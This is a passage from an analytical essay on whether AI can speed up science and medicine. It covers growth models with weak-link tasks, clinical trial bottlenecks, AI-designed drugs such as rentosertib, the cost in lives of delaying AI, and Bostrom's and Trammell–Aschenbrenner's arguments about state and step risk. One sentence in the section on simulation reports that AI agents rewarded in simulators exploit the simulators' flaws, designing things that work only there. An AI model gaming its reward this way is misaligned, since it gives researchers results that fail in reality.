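Economists reach a similar conclusion from the theory of growth. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, treat research as a large set of tasks, some done by machines and some by people. The outcome depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for a lack of another. If it is below one, the inputs are poor substitutes, in the way that more telescopes do not make up for a lack of astronomers.

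Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give a compact version:

Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Y is total output, Yᵢ is the amount of task i that gets done, and σ is the elasticity of substitution. With two tasks and σ = 1/2, the formula reduces to Y = 1/(1/Y₁ + 1/Y₂). If both tasks are at 2, output is 1. Raising the first task a hundredfold, to 200, raises output only to 1.98. As the first task grows without limit, output approaches 2, the level of the unimproved task. Jones and Tonetti call tasks that limit output in this way weak links.

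Aghion and colleagues write that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve", and they work out what this means for automated research. If machines take over some research tasks and then automation stops, progress gets a one-time boost, but in the long run human researchers are the scarce input again. If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks every year, research can keep growing steadily, because the same number of people concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If machines take over every task, human researchers no longer limit growth, and it can accelerate so much that incomes in the model become infinite within a finite time. That is a sign that the model has stopped describing the real world, but it still shows how much growth depends on automating the last few tasks.

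Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, quantifies this for research itself in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). Wages make up about two thirds of research spending, and machines, buildings and materials make up the rest. If a laboratory must combine its inputs in fixed proportions, his formula for better machines becomes the one above, with s as a share of spending instead of time. He mostly uses a milder assumption, an elasticity of substitution of one half. The table shows how much the same research budget could achieve under that assumption if AI became *infinitely* good at what it does. The 50% row applies his formula to a case he does not work out.

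| What becomes infinitely productive | Maximum speedup |
|---|---|
| Half of the non-labor tasks | 1.44 times |
| All of the non-labor tasks | 2.25 times |
| All of them, plus 25% of the tasks people do now | 4 times |
| All of them, plus 50% of the tasks people do now | 9 times |
| All of them, plus 90% of the tasks people do now | 225 times |

AI would have to take over about 53% of human research tasks to reach Amodei's factor of ten. That may be harder than it sounds, because the lower rows rest on the generous assumption that microscopes and particle accelerators also become infinitely productive. Benjamin Jones acknowledges this. He expects enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, where nearly all the work is thinking, and possibly modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

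The result also depends heavily on the elasticity. With fixed proportions, the 225 in the last row drops to 15. Nobody knows the elasticity of research well enough to choose between those numbers, so I trust such models' rankings of fields much more than any particular speedup.

### What the growth models predict

Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, while existing machines kept improving at their actual pace, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. In terms of the speedup formula, a rising k would have achieved little without a rising s. The estimate's obvious weakness is that they asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated in which year, a measurement they themselves call "heroic".

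They then simulate an economy in which automation produces ideas and those ideas lead to more automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, incomes in 2060 are only 13% higher than they would be at constant growth. If machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, annual growth approaches 10% by 2040 and incomes explode by about 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. These figures come from a preliminary draft dated March 2026.

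*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) attributes most of the disagreement between economists and AI companies to weak links. Optimists reply that the economists' simulations automate tasks too slowly. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) reports 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% because automation will happen earlier than the economists assume. The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about how soon the last tasks will be automated, which a model fitted to the past seventy years can't settle.

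Income growth is also a poor measure of scientific progress. A cure for a rare disease could save many lives but barely raise national income, so slow growth in these models doesn't rule out fast progress in medicine.

### A thousand times the effort

The world has tried adding researchers before, which is one reason to doubt that a thousandfold effort would bring Piper's cure for cancer forward from 2200 to only years away. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* raises this as a complication for anyone who expects more researchers to mean more growth. Charles Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that American growth has stayed at about 2% a year for 150 years.

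Bloom and colleagues looked at the puzzle in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that research productivity had fallen almost everywhere they looked. Keeping up Moore's law, the regular doubling of the density of computer chips, took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Growth economists describe this with an equation for new ideas:

new ideas per year = q × R^λ × Q^φ

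R is research effort, Q is the stock of existing ideas, and q is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up research, and φ measures whether past ideas make new ones easier or harder to find. Jones and Tonetti take λ = 1 and φ = −2 from Bloom and colleagues. With these values, each time Q doubles, keeping it growing at the same percentage rate takes eight times as much research effort. A permanent thousandfold increase in effort would eventually make Q only about ten times as large as it would otherwise have been at that date.

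This weakens Piper's inference less than one might expect, because she was asking how long it takes to reach a *fixed* goal. If ideas about cancer get harder to find along the way, anyone who guessed 2200 has presumably allowed for that already. The speedup towards a fixed goal depends on λ, that is, on how much of the extra effort is wasted because researchers duplicate each other's work or wait for each other's results.

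With λ = 1 there is no waste, and the 177 years from 2023 to 2200 shrink to an implausible nine weeks. With λ = 0.5, a thousandfold increase in effort makes research 1,000^0.5, or about 32, times as fast, and the work takes about 6 years. With λ = 0.25, research is about 5.6 times as fast, and the work takes about 31 years. Both lower values are assumptions, because nobody has increased research effort a thousandfold and measured the result. So "within years" is right if λ is about 0.5, but if λ is 0.25 it should be "within decades".

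Two corrections make the wait longer. The first is for growth in the number of human researchers, which whoever guessed 2200 probably expected. If the number grew by 2% a year, the period up to 2200 would contain more than nine times as much research as 177 years at today's level, and the waits of 6 and 31 years would become about 15 and 51 years. The second is for steps that no amount of effort can shorten. Even without growth in researchers, five years of such steps would bring the wait at λ = 0.5 to about ten years, with those steps taking up half of it.

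The value of λ probably differs between fields, and between goals within a field. Amodei argues that most of the big discoveries in biology don't depend on one another, so researchers could pursue many of them at once. That suggests λ is fairly high for biology as a whole, but it would be lower for a single cure that needs a long series of results, each building on the one before.

### Can AI get round the bottlenecks?

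All these calculations assume the slow steps are fixed. Amodei thinks this is wrong in the long run. He expects these steps to limit AI at first, but expects AI to find more and more ways around them, such as cell tests that replace tests on live animals, or instruments that collect the missing data. If he is right, s in the speedup formula would rise over time. The elasticity that economists estimate from past data would also be too low, because a good enough inventor can find substitutes for inputs that used to have none. I think the disagreement between the optimists and the economists depends mainly on whether AI can find these ways around the slow steps.

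One promising approach is to choose experiments better. King's second robot scientist, Eve, tested chemical compounds as possible drugs and used the results of each round to decide what to test next. King considers it the origin of today's self-driving laboratories, in which software selects, runs and analyzes physical experiments in a loop. Such a laboratory can't make cells grow faster, but it may need fewer rounds of growing them. In the field where AI could speed up only 40% of the work, if better choices cut the other 60% to a tenth of its length, the speedup would rise from 1.7 to about 16. Whether AI can eliminate nine out of ten experiments is unknown, and the savings surely vary, but the example shows that a field with slow experiments won't necessarily progress slowly.

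Simulation is a more doubtful route. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, value simulations for filtering out bad ideas before anyone pays for an experiment. They don't accept simulations as replacements for experiments, because simulations are often crude and AI agents are good at exploiting their flaws. An agent rewarded for a high score in a simulator may find a design that works only there. Tomašev and colleagues are similarly cautious about existing data such as medical records, which can show that two things are correlated but usually can't prove that one causes the other.

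Tomašev and colleagues expect new hypotheses to become almost free while physical tests stay expensive, so untested ideas would accumulate. They conclude that acceleration may be "highly jagged", with the fastest progress in fields where a computer can check the results. All of them work at Google DeepMind, which builds AI for science, so they have little reason to exaggerate the obstacles.

The historical evidence is mixed. The cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen by several orders of magnitude, which shows that a slow and expensive physical step can become cheap. But the inflation-adjusted cost of each drug approved in the United States doubled roughly every nine years, even though the early steps of drug development sped up enormously as computers got better at designing molecules and machines got faster at screening them.

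Some of the slow steps are institutional. Clinical trials need volunteers, and Tomašev and colleagues worry that AI could make them harder to find, since treatments tailored to small groups of patients leave fewer suitable people for each trial. Amodei warned in a 2026 essay that, without reform, many new drug candidates arriving at once would "simply jam or overload" the regulators. He wants regulators to set standards now for accepting AI predictions of toxicity, better choices of dose, and computer-generated control groups, so that they can drop unnecessary tests as soon as the replacements work. Even mathematics has too few people to review AI-written proofs for the shared library.

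The 2026 work consists of models, cost trends and informed argument, and none of it is based on observations of AI as capable as Amodei's country of geniuses, so it doesn't prove that these limits will hold. But Amodei, who is about as optimistic as anyone, also names testing and approval as the places where progress could get stuck.

### Every field, but not equally

"All fields at once" can mean that every field speeds up somewhat, or that they all speed up by the same amount. The first is probably true, because every field involves reading, planning and analysis that AI could speed up. Even small gains matter. A speedup of about 1.7 times would fit 177 years of medical progress into about 107.

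AI is very unlikely to speed up every field equally. Fields would need to have the same share of work that AI can do, and be equally able to use parallel effort and equally lucky in getting around their slow steps. Nothing in the theory or the record so far suggests that they are this similar. The gap between fields will probably be widest in the first years after very capable AI arrives, and will probably narrow later if AI gets better at designing experiments and building instruments.

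The argument against slowing AI could still hold if AI greatly sped up only the fields where a delay does the most harm. But the most important of these is medicine, which has some of the worst bottlenecks.

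## How soon would faster research save lives, and what would a delay cost?

The drug rentosertib illustrates the bottlenecks in medicine. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. The biotechnology company Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose what the drug should act on and to design the molecule, so rentosertib is about the best test so far of how much time AI can save.

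### From target to patient

Drug developers start with a target, usually a protein they think plays a part in the disease. Insilico's AI picked a protein called TNIK. Chemists then need a molecule that acts on the target and has few other effects, and finding one normally means making and testing many. Insilico says it got from the target to a molecule worth developing in about 18 months, a job that often takes three or four years.

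Tests in cells and animals come next, but they are poor predictors of what happens in people. *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of 1,257 rodent studies of treatments for acute injuries, found that only 20% led to human trials. The reviewers could trace the outcomes of 83 of the drugs that reached human trials. Three were clear successes, meaning new drugs approved for the injury studied, and four more succeeded with caveats.

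Human trials have three phases. In Phase I, researchers give rising doses to a small group of people, usually healthy volunteers, to check safety. Phase II tests the drug on a modest number of patients to see whether it works and at what dose. Phase III repeats the test on many more patients and provides the main evidence for approval. After that, the company still has to make the drug in quantity, and somebody has to pay for it.

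The table gives typical figures. The success rates for Phases I and II come from *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, and the Phase III rate comes from Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*. The times for individual steps are approximate.

| Step | Typical time | Share that succeed | What AI can shorten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target and molecule | 3 to 5 years | Very few molecules | A good deal, perhaps half |
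| Animal tests | 1 to 2 years | Few treatments later work in people | Some toxicity tests, if regulators accept predictions |
| Phase I | 1 to 2 years | 40–65% | Little time, but fewer drugs may fail |
| Phase II | About 3 years | About 40% | Recruitment and choice of dose |
| Phase III | 3 to 4 years | About 58% | Recruitment and analysis, but not the follow-up |
| Approval | About 1 year | Most | Paperwork |
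| Manufacture and access | Months to decades | Varies by country | Some production costs |

If the Phase I success rate is 50%, a drug's chance of passing all three phases is 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.58, or about 12%. That is close to the usual estimate that one in ten drugs entering trials succeeds.

Clinical trials have recently become slower. Brian O'Dwyer, an executive at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug companies, reports in Applied Clinical Trials' *Clinical Trials Day and the Changing Equation of R&D Success* (2026) that clinical development took 10 years from start to finish in 2025, up from 8.9 the year before. Enrolling patients took 16.3 months, up from 14.9. Idle time between trials also grew by three months, according to IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026). These figures are little evidence of what AI can do, since most drugs that finished in 2025 had entered trials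 long before current models existed. But they do mean that AI has not yet sped up the system as a whole.

### The covid vaccines

The covid vaccines are the standard example of fast medical development. In January 2020, once the virus's genetic sequence was public, Moderna and US government scientists designed their vaccine in two days. The first volunteer received a dose in March, and American regulators authorized the vaccine in December, about 340 days after it was designed. An AI that produced the design instantly would have saved two days.

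Delivery took longer still. At the end of 2021, a year after the first authorizations, more than half of the world's people had received a covid vaccine dose, but fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had.

On the other hand, 11 months is about a tenth of the usual time for clinical development. Governments achieved this largely by paying companies to overlap the trial phases and to start production before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. So people can shorten testing greatly when they want to, though AI played little part in this speedup.

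The physician Emilia Javorsky doubts that this could happen with other diseases. In an interview with the Center for Humane Technology, she pointed out that covid symptoms appear within 7 to 10 days of exposure, so researchers can quickly count who falls ill in a trial. In trials for cancer or Alzheimer's disease, they often have to follow patients for five or six years. Scientists had also worked on mRNA, the technology behind Moderna's vaccine, for more than a decade before the pandemic.

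### How AI-designed drugs are doing

Testing rentosertib in people has already taken longer than designing it. In its Phase IIa trial, published in 2025, 71 patients in China took the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Patients on the highest dose could breathe out about 98 milliliters more at the end than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out about 20 less. This is encouraging, but each group had only about 18 people, so chance could explain much of the difference.

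*Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial* (McTiernan, 2026) reported in July that the drug had moved on to Phase III, and Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first patient's dose on 9 September. The company calls this the world's first Phase III trial of a drug from *generative* AI. The word "generative" matters because Takeda's psoriasis drug zasocitinib, which came from a platform combining physics simulations with machine learning, had already succeeded in Phase III in 2025.

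Rentosertib's next trial may resemble that of admilparant, a competing drug for the same lung disease. Bristol Myers Squibb's Phase III trial of admilparant enrolled about 1,255 adults and measured their breathing after 52 weeks (Johnson, 2026, *ALOFT-IPF*). The lower dose beat the placebo, but the higher dose missed statistical significance. If Insilico needs a trial of that size and length and recruits at the average speed, the trial will finish in about January 2029, and patients could get the drug in about 2030. That would be roughly eleven years after the project started, with AI having shortened the process by perhaps two years.

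Enough AI-designed drugs are now in trials to compare their success rates with those of other drugs. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* describes an analysis in which 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, well above the usual rate, but only about 40% passed Phase II, which is about the usual rate. More recent figures are similar. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that 75% of AI-enabled programs at small companies succeeded in Phase I, and that these programs did no better than comparable ones in Phase II. Too few AI-designed drugs have finished Phase III to compare success rates there.

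These results suggest that AI can now design molecules that are safe and behave predictably in the body, which is most of what Phase I tests, but is not yet good at identifying which targets matter in a disease, which decides Phase II. Some of the Phase I advantage may not come from AI. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites the objection that most AI drug programs work on well-understood biology, where safety problems are less likely anyway.

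Goldman Sachs is more optimistic. Its analysis of about 100 AI-developed candidates, summarized in Faster, Please!'s *Must AI cure cancer?*, found better results in Phase II as well, and an overall success rate of about 10%, compared with a historical 6%. It also expects AI to cut about three years from the 10 to 15 it takes to develop a new drug, with half of the time saved in early discovery. All these samples are small, and the researchers had to decide which drugs count as AI drugs, so the disagreement over Phase II is unsurprising. As of mid-2026, no drug labeled "AI-discovered" had reached the market, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*.

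### Is intelligence what medicine lacks?

Javorsky thinks the AI companies have misunderstood the problem. She works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, so she is not neutral about slowing AI. But she has run clinical trials, and her father died of cancer. In *How AI Can, and Can't, Cure Cancer* (March 2026), she argued that AI excels where the rules are complete and feedback is instant, as in chess, and that medicine offers neither.

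Her best argument is that cancer researchers have no data comparable to what AlphaFold learned from. AlphaFold could learn to predict protein shapes because biologists had spent decades depositing measured structures in a shared database. The United States does not even have a national collection of cancer genetics and scans in compatible formats. Some of the missing data are also hard to get however much money is spent. Measuring what is inside a tumor cell usually kills it, according to Transformer's article, so researchers can't watch the same cell become resistant to a drug.

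She also blames incentives, which designing a better drug doesn't change. Several companies have developed promising antibiotics, some with the help of AI, and then struggled because doctors rightly keep new antibiotics in reserve, which limits sales.

Some of her other evidence is weak. She writes that by some estimates medical knowledge was doubling every 73 days by 2020, yet cures did not follow. That rate means growing 32-fold in a year, which may be possible for data but surely not for what a doctor would call knowledge. US drug approvals rose from an average of 25 a year in 2000–2010 to about 50 a year in 2018–2024, according to *The Pharmaceutical Industry in 2025*, though she says they have been flat for decades. The American death rate from cancer has also fallen by about a third since 1991, though much of that is because fewer people smoke.

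She is probably right that no computer could simulate even a minute of a human body, but predicting a result does not always require simulating it. AlphaFold learned from examples to predict a protein's folded shape, without simulating the folding atom by atom. An AI might similarly learn which drugs work without simulating a patient, but only if it had the examples, which is why her argument about data is stronger.

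Emma Pierson, an AI professor at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her a high risk of breast and ovarian cancer, and she had her ovaries removed at 35. In *I'd Rather Risk Cancer Than See AI Move This Fast* (The Atlantic, June 2026), she explains why she nevertheless hopes that more powerful AI will arrive late.

Part of her reason is that she doesn't expect AI to cure cancer soon. A chess program can generate data by playing itself over and over, but cancer data come from slow experiments, and experimenting freely on patients would be unethical. She advised on a survey in which most AI experts expected slower progress than the heads of the AI companies do. She also thinks researchers have yet to make full use of the AI they already have. Her students now describe a medical analysis in plain English and let AI write the code.

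Her other reason is that AI affects much more than medicine, and institutions are not ready for it. The two reasons support each other, because someone who expects no cure from AI within ten years gives up little by waiting one more year. A patient who shared Pierson's fears but believed Amodei's timeline would face a much harder choice.

### Can AI speed up the trials too?

The skeptics are right that trials are slow, but AI could still help in several ways, including by raising success rates. If AI raised the Phase I success rate to 85% and changed nothing else, a drug's chance of passing all three phases would rise from about 12% to 20%. If it also chose better targets and raised the Phase II rate from 40% to 60%, that chance would be about 30%. No single drug would arrive sooner, but the same number of drugs entering trials would produce about two and a half times as many treatments.

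Ruxandra Teslo, who campaigns for faster trials, wrote her essay in response to Amodei's suggestion that better drugs could shorten clinical trials to about a year. She argues that he confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. In osteoporosis, her example, an unusually good rat model lets companies pick promising drugs, and 83.7% of Phase III trials succeed. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development, because researchers have to wait for enough participants to break bones. A Phase III osteoporosis trial needs 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years, and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

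Teslo is mostly right, but success and speed are not quite separate. As Amodei notes, a drug with a larger effect needs a smaller trial. For a typical comparison of two groups, the number of patients needed in each is roughly:

n = 16σ² / δ²

Here σ is how much results vary between patients, and δ is the difference the drug makes. If a drug works twice as well, its trial needs a quarter as many patients, about 314 instead of 1,255. At the same rate of recruitment, the trial would fill up in about 4 months instead of 16. Follow-up would still take a year, so the whole trial would take 16 months instead of 28. Regulators may also insist on more patients to look for side effects. A trial needs about 3,000 people on the drug for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a side effect that strikes one person in a thousand.

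To shorten follow-up, researchers need surrogate endpoints, early measurements that reliably predict how patients will do later. Surrogates also attract investment. Teslo cites a 2015 study which found that research on blood cancers, where US regulators usually accept surrogates, drew 112% more private investment than research on solid tumors. AI could help find such measurements, and Amodei considers them especially important for aging and brain diseases. But proving that a surrogate works requires data from long human trials. This took 12 years for bone density in osteoporosis, which Teslo attributes to scattered data, weak funding and an opaque approval process rather than a lack of scientific ability.

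Much of the possible speedup doesn't depend on AI. In Australia, most early trials can start once an ethics committee approves them, without the regulator's permission, and industry leaders told Teslo that these trials start about twice as fast as in the United States. *Financing drug development via adaptive platform trials* describes a shared trial for the nerve disease ALS that tests several drugs and combines Phases II and III. The shared trial takes about 3.1 years per drug, while separate trials typically take 6.7 years.

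Roland reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has issued draft guidance on how companies may use AI in their applications. This is still far from accepting a computer's prediction in place of a trial. Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) argues that any model used as evidence should first be validated against what happened to real patients, not just against other models. That seems sensible, but gathering the evidence will take years.

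### What a year's delay would cost

Suppose that AI-aided medicine would in the end prevent B deaths a year, and that something moves its whole path back by d years. The total cost is then:

cost of delay = d × B

How quickly the benefits build up does not affect the total number of lives lost to a delay. If b(t) is the number of deaths prevented in year t, a delay of d years replaces b(t) with b(t − d). If b(t) levels off at B deaths prevented per year, the gap between the two curves adds up to d × B over time.

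About 62 million people die each year, or 170,000 a day, somewhat more than Piper's figure of 150,000. If AI would eventually prevent 10% of these deaths, B is 6.2 million, and a one-year delay would lead to about 6 million more deaths, or 17,000 for each day of delay. These deaths would be spread over time. If the benefits built up evenly over 20 years, the delay would cause about 310,000 more deaths in each of those years. Nobody could identify the victims, which is a reason to do the calculation.

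However, d is the delay to *medicine*, and slowing AI by a year would probably delay medicine by less than a year. Researchers would go on using the models they have, and drugs already in trials would carry on. Suppose that better AI would make medical progress v times as fast as it is with existing AI. During a year without the better AI, medicine still covers 1/v of the ground it would otherwise have covered, so the delay is:

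d = 1 − 1/v

The table shows the loss from a one-year delay in AI progress for three values of the speedup, v. Goldman's estimate that AI will shorten drug development by 20–25% corresponds to a speedup of about 1.3, though applying a figure for single drugs to all of medicine is crude. The 1.7 comes from the earlier example of a field where AI can do 40% of the work, and 10 is the speedup Amodei hopes for in biology.

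| Speedup from better AI | Delay to medicine | If AI would prevent 1% of deaths | 10% of deaths | 50% of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 0.23 years | 140,000 lives | 1.4 million | 7.2 million |
| 1.7 times | 0.41 years | 260,000 lives | 2.6 million | 12.8 million |
| 10 times | 0.90 years | 560,000 lives | 5.6 million | 27.9 million |

The estimates range from 140,000 to 28 million lives, a factor of 200, and nobody has the evidence to narrow the range much. The record of AI-designed drugs so far best fits the top row of the table. If Javorsky's skepticism is right, a delay would lead to fewer deaths, but even the lowest estimate is a great many people.

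The calculation also treats each death as permanently prevented, but medicine can only postpone death. If the average gain were 10 years, saving 6.2 million lives would add 62 million years of life, an average of just under three days per person alive.

Limited access also reduces the benefits. Of the 79 new drugs launched worldwide in 2025, 30 were available only in China, according to the IQVIA Institute. CAR T therapy, which reprograms a patient's own immune cells to attack cancer, costs more than $400,000 in the United States. Five million young children die each year, many of them from pneumonia, diarrhea or malaria, which doctors already know how to treat. New discoveries would help these children only if they made treatment cheaper or easier to deliver.

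Josh Cason wrote that the terminally ill could not wait, but very few people who are terminally ill today would live to take a drug that AI designs in 2027, whether or not anyone slows AI. If clinical development takes 10 years, that drug would reach most patients in about 2037. People who are terminally ill now have more to hope for from uses of AI that skip most of the pipeline, such as better diagnosis or finding an existing drug that works for their disease. A delay would mostly harm people who will fall ill in the late 2030s and after, including many who are healthy now.

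A long slowdown could do more harm than the table suggests, because it could delay the point when AI finds ways around the slow trials. Javorsky suggests that the race to superintelligence takes money from medicine, which would make a slowdown less harmful. She compares a projected $540 billion of private spending on AI in 2026 with the National Cancer Institute's $7.2 billion budget. But investors who left AI would not necessarily put their money into cancer research, and drug research funding in 2025 was still well above its pre-pandemic level.

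Delays in medicine also have causes unrelated to caution about AI. Between 2024 and 2025, average clinical development time grew by 1.1 years. Part of that increase may reflect a change in which drugs happened to finish, but if the increase lasted, it would delay new drugs by more than a one-year pause in AI would in any row of the table. Governments could recover that year by reforming trials, whether or not they slow AI.

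## Would slowing AI leave other dangerous technologies free to advance?

A slowdown may do more than delay cures. On the strong version of the fourth premise, it would also make the world wait longer for AI's protection against engineered pandemics, nuclear war and other threats. Nick Bostrom made this argument more than twenty years ago, and his statement of it is still the best.

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether superintelligence or advanced nanotechnology, which people might use in war or terrorism, should come first. He thought that someone will probably build superintelligence eventually if it is possible, so humanity will have to face its risks either way. If superintelligence came first and turned out well, it could guard against the dangers of nanotechnology. If nanotechnology came first, humanity would have to survive it and then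 face the risks of superintelligence too. He concluded that the safest course was to build superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible".

Suppose that nanotechnology has a 5% chance of destroying civilization and superintelligence a 10% chance. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 10%. If nanotechnology comes first, civilization faces both risks, and the total is 1 − 0.95 × 0.90, or 14.5%, which is 4.5 percentage points higher.

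In chapter 14 of his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom extended the argument to other technologies, such as synthetic biology. He wrote that there could be a case for hurrying even if superintelligence were the riskiest technology. But he pointed out that this assumes superintelligence is equally dangerous whenever it arrives. If people would use the extra time to learn how to control it, waiting might be safer. In the example above, developing nanotechnology first would be safer if the wait lowered the risk from superintelligence from 10% to below about 5.3%.

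### State risk and step risk

Bostrom's book also distinguishes state risk from step risk. State risk builds up for as long as the world stays in a given condition. For example, while countries keep nuclear weapons ready to launch, every year brings some chance of nuclear war, so forty years are more dangerous than twenty. Step risk comes from making a particular advance and doesn't grow with the time the advance takes. The standard example is switching on the first superintelligence.

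Moving faster therefore reduces state risk but not step risk. A world that gets out of a dangerous condition in half the time runs about half the risk, but reaching a dangerous step sooner still means taking the same step, with less time to prepare.

Stephen McAleese put rough numbers on this trade-off in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022). He guessed that a superintelligence built that year would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research on alignment (getting AI to pursue the goals people intend) would lower that chance by about one percentage point. On these numbers, a year's delay makes the world safer unless all other dangers add more than about one percentage point of risk in that year.

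Natural disasters pose far less risk than this. McAleese uses the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that asteroids, supervolcanoes and the like have about a 1 in 10,000 chance per century of causing an existential catastrophe, or 0.0001% a year. Human-made dangers are much larger. Ord's estimates in *The Precipice* (2020) for everything except AI add up to about 9% for the century, or 0.09% a year, with engineered pandemics among the largest. On these estimates, a year's delay would remove about ten times as much risk as it adds.

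That result depends on the guess about alignment research, which McAleese calls very uncertain. If a year of research removed only a tenth of a point, the two sides would roughly balance.

### How speed changes the total risk

Let A be the level of technology and v the speed at which it advances. Suppose that the yearly hazard is:

hazard = h(A) · v^ζ

Here h(A) is how dangerous things are at technology level A, and the exponent ζ (the Greek letter zeta) is how strongly the danger depends on speed. At speed v, the world takes dA/v years to get through a small stretch of progress dA. The risk from that stretch is the hazard multiplied by the time. Adding up all the stretches gives the total risk over a given advance:

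X = ∫ h(A) · v^(ζ−1) dA

X can be greater than one, so it is not itself a probability. The chance of getting through the whole advance safely is e^−X.

If ζ = 0, which is pure state risk, the hazard doesn't depend on speed, so doubling the speed halves X. If ζ = 1, which is step risk, doubling the speed doubles the hazard but halves the time, so X stays the same. If ζ is greater than 1, each advance becomes more dangerous when it is made faster, for example because people have no time to learn from one accident before they start the next experiment. The table shows the chance of a catastrophe during an advance for which X is 0.1 at the current speed.

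| ζ | Half speed | Current speed | Double speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (state risk) | 18.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| 1 (step risk) | 9.5% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1.5 | 6.8% | 9.5% | 13.2% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 9.5% | 18.1% |

These figures assume that the world completes the advance. If the world stopped for good, it would avoid all the risk of the remaining steps, even with ζ = 1.

The world probably faces both kinds of risk at once. Suppose the hazard is a + b·v², where a is state risk and the second term is a danger that comes from advancing and gets worse with haste. An advance that would take T years at the current speed, v = 1, then carries a total risk of:

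X = T · (a/v + b·v)

The total risk is lowest at v = √(a/b). With a = 0.1% and b = 0.4% a year, the safest speed is half the current one. An advance that takes ten years at full speed would have a total risk of 5%, compared with 4% at half speed. At a quarter of the speed the risk would be 5% again, because the world would spend forty years exposed to the state risk. If b were only 0.025%, the safest speed would be double the current one. Nobody has measured b, so we can't use the formula to decide whether the world should speed up or slow down. It does show that a moderate slowdown can reduce risk even when a severe one would not.

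### Trammell and Aschenbrenner's case for speed

The formula for X simplifies one by the economist Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, who has since founded an investment fund focused on AI. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), they argue that someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival usually should not want technology to advance more slowly.

A model of pure state risk assumes that the hazard depends only on the level of technology and is always above zero, and that technology keeps advancing without limit. If the hazard eventually falls fast enough for the total risk to be finite, getting through the dangerous levels sooner improves the odds of survival. If it doesn't, a catastrophe is certain sooner or later, and a temporary burst of speed makes no difference. Going faster doesn't reduce the chance of long-term survival in either case, even if it makes the next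 few decades more dangerous.

This doesn't explain why the hazard would ever fall. Trammell and Aschenbrenner suggest that safety is a luxury. As people get richer, another dollar of spending matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so they will give up more for safety. In their model, a planner decides each year how much consumption to sacrifice to lower the hazard. If the value of extra consumption falls quickly enough as people get richer, the hazard first rises and then falls. They call this an "existential risk Kuznets curve", after a similar curve some economists have found for pollution. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains the same idea in an earlier version of the model. Faster growth makes each year more dangerous at first, but people live through fewer such years before they are rich enough to sacrifice a lot of consumption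 for safety.

For illustration, Trammell and Aschenbrenner simulate a world in which technology grows by 2% a year and the present hazard is about 0.1% a year, a figure they take from the economist Nicholas Stern. In this simulation, the hazard starts to fall about 25 years from now, and humanity's chance of long-term survival is about 65%. If technology jumps ahead by ten years overnight, the world skips ten years of hazard, which add up to about 1.1%, and the chance of survival rises by about 0.7 percentage points.

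In the model, moving faster brings a small gain. That gain would disappear if the same leap left people less time to make AI safe and so made it 1.1% more likely to cause an existential catastrophe.

With step risk, their results are less favorable to speed. Going faster makes no direct difference if ζ = 1, as in two models by the economist Charles Jones, and it raises the total risk if ζ is higher. A good policy response can change this. When dangers come thick and fast, the planner spends more on safety, and some safety measures cover many dangers at once. Monitoring wastewater for new diseases, for example, costs about the same however many risky experiments are under way. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that once the planner is already paying for safety, going briefly faster lowers risk if:

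ζ < 1 + β/(γ − 1)

β is how strongly the hazard responds to safety efforts, and γ is how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. They assume that β is above 1, and economists commonly put γ at 2 or less, so even ζ = 2 would meet the condition. But they admit that the model exaggerates how widely safety measures can be shared. Protective equipment, for instance, has to be bought separately for each laboratory.

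In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the rate of technological growth that minimizes risk "is typically positive and may easily be high", but they recognize that it can have an upper limit. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary on the revised paper, quotes a passage on hazards that rise more than proportionally with the speed of experimentation. In that case, faster growth increases the risk from new experiments, and the safest rate is finite but above zero, as in the example with a and b.

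2PM draws a much stronger conclusion, that freezing progress "mathematically guarantees eventual catastrophe". This is true in the model if the freeze lasts forever and the hazard never falls. The second condition assumes that people living with the same technology for centuries would never get better at handling it. Even then, at a hazard of 0.1% a year, the chance of a catastrophe would take almost 700 years to reach one half. The result is a good reason not to stop technology permanently, but it has very little bearing on a pause of a year or two.

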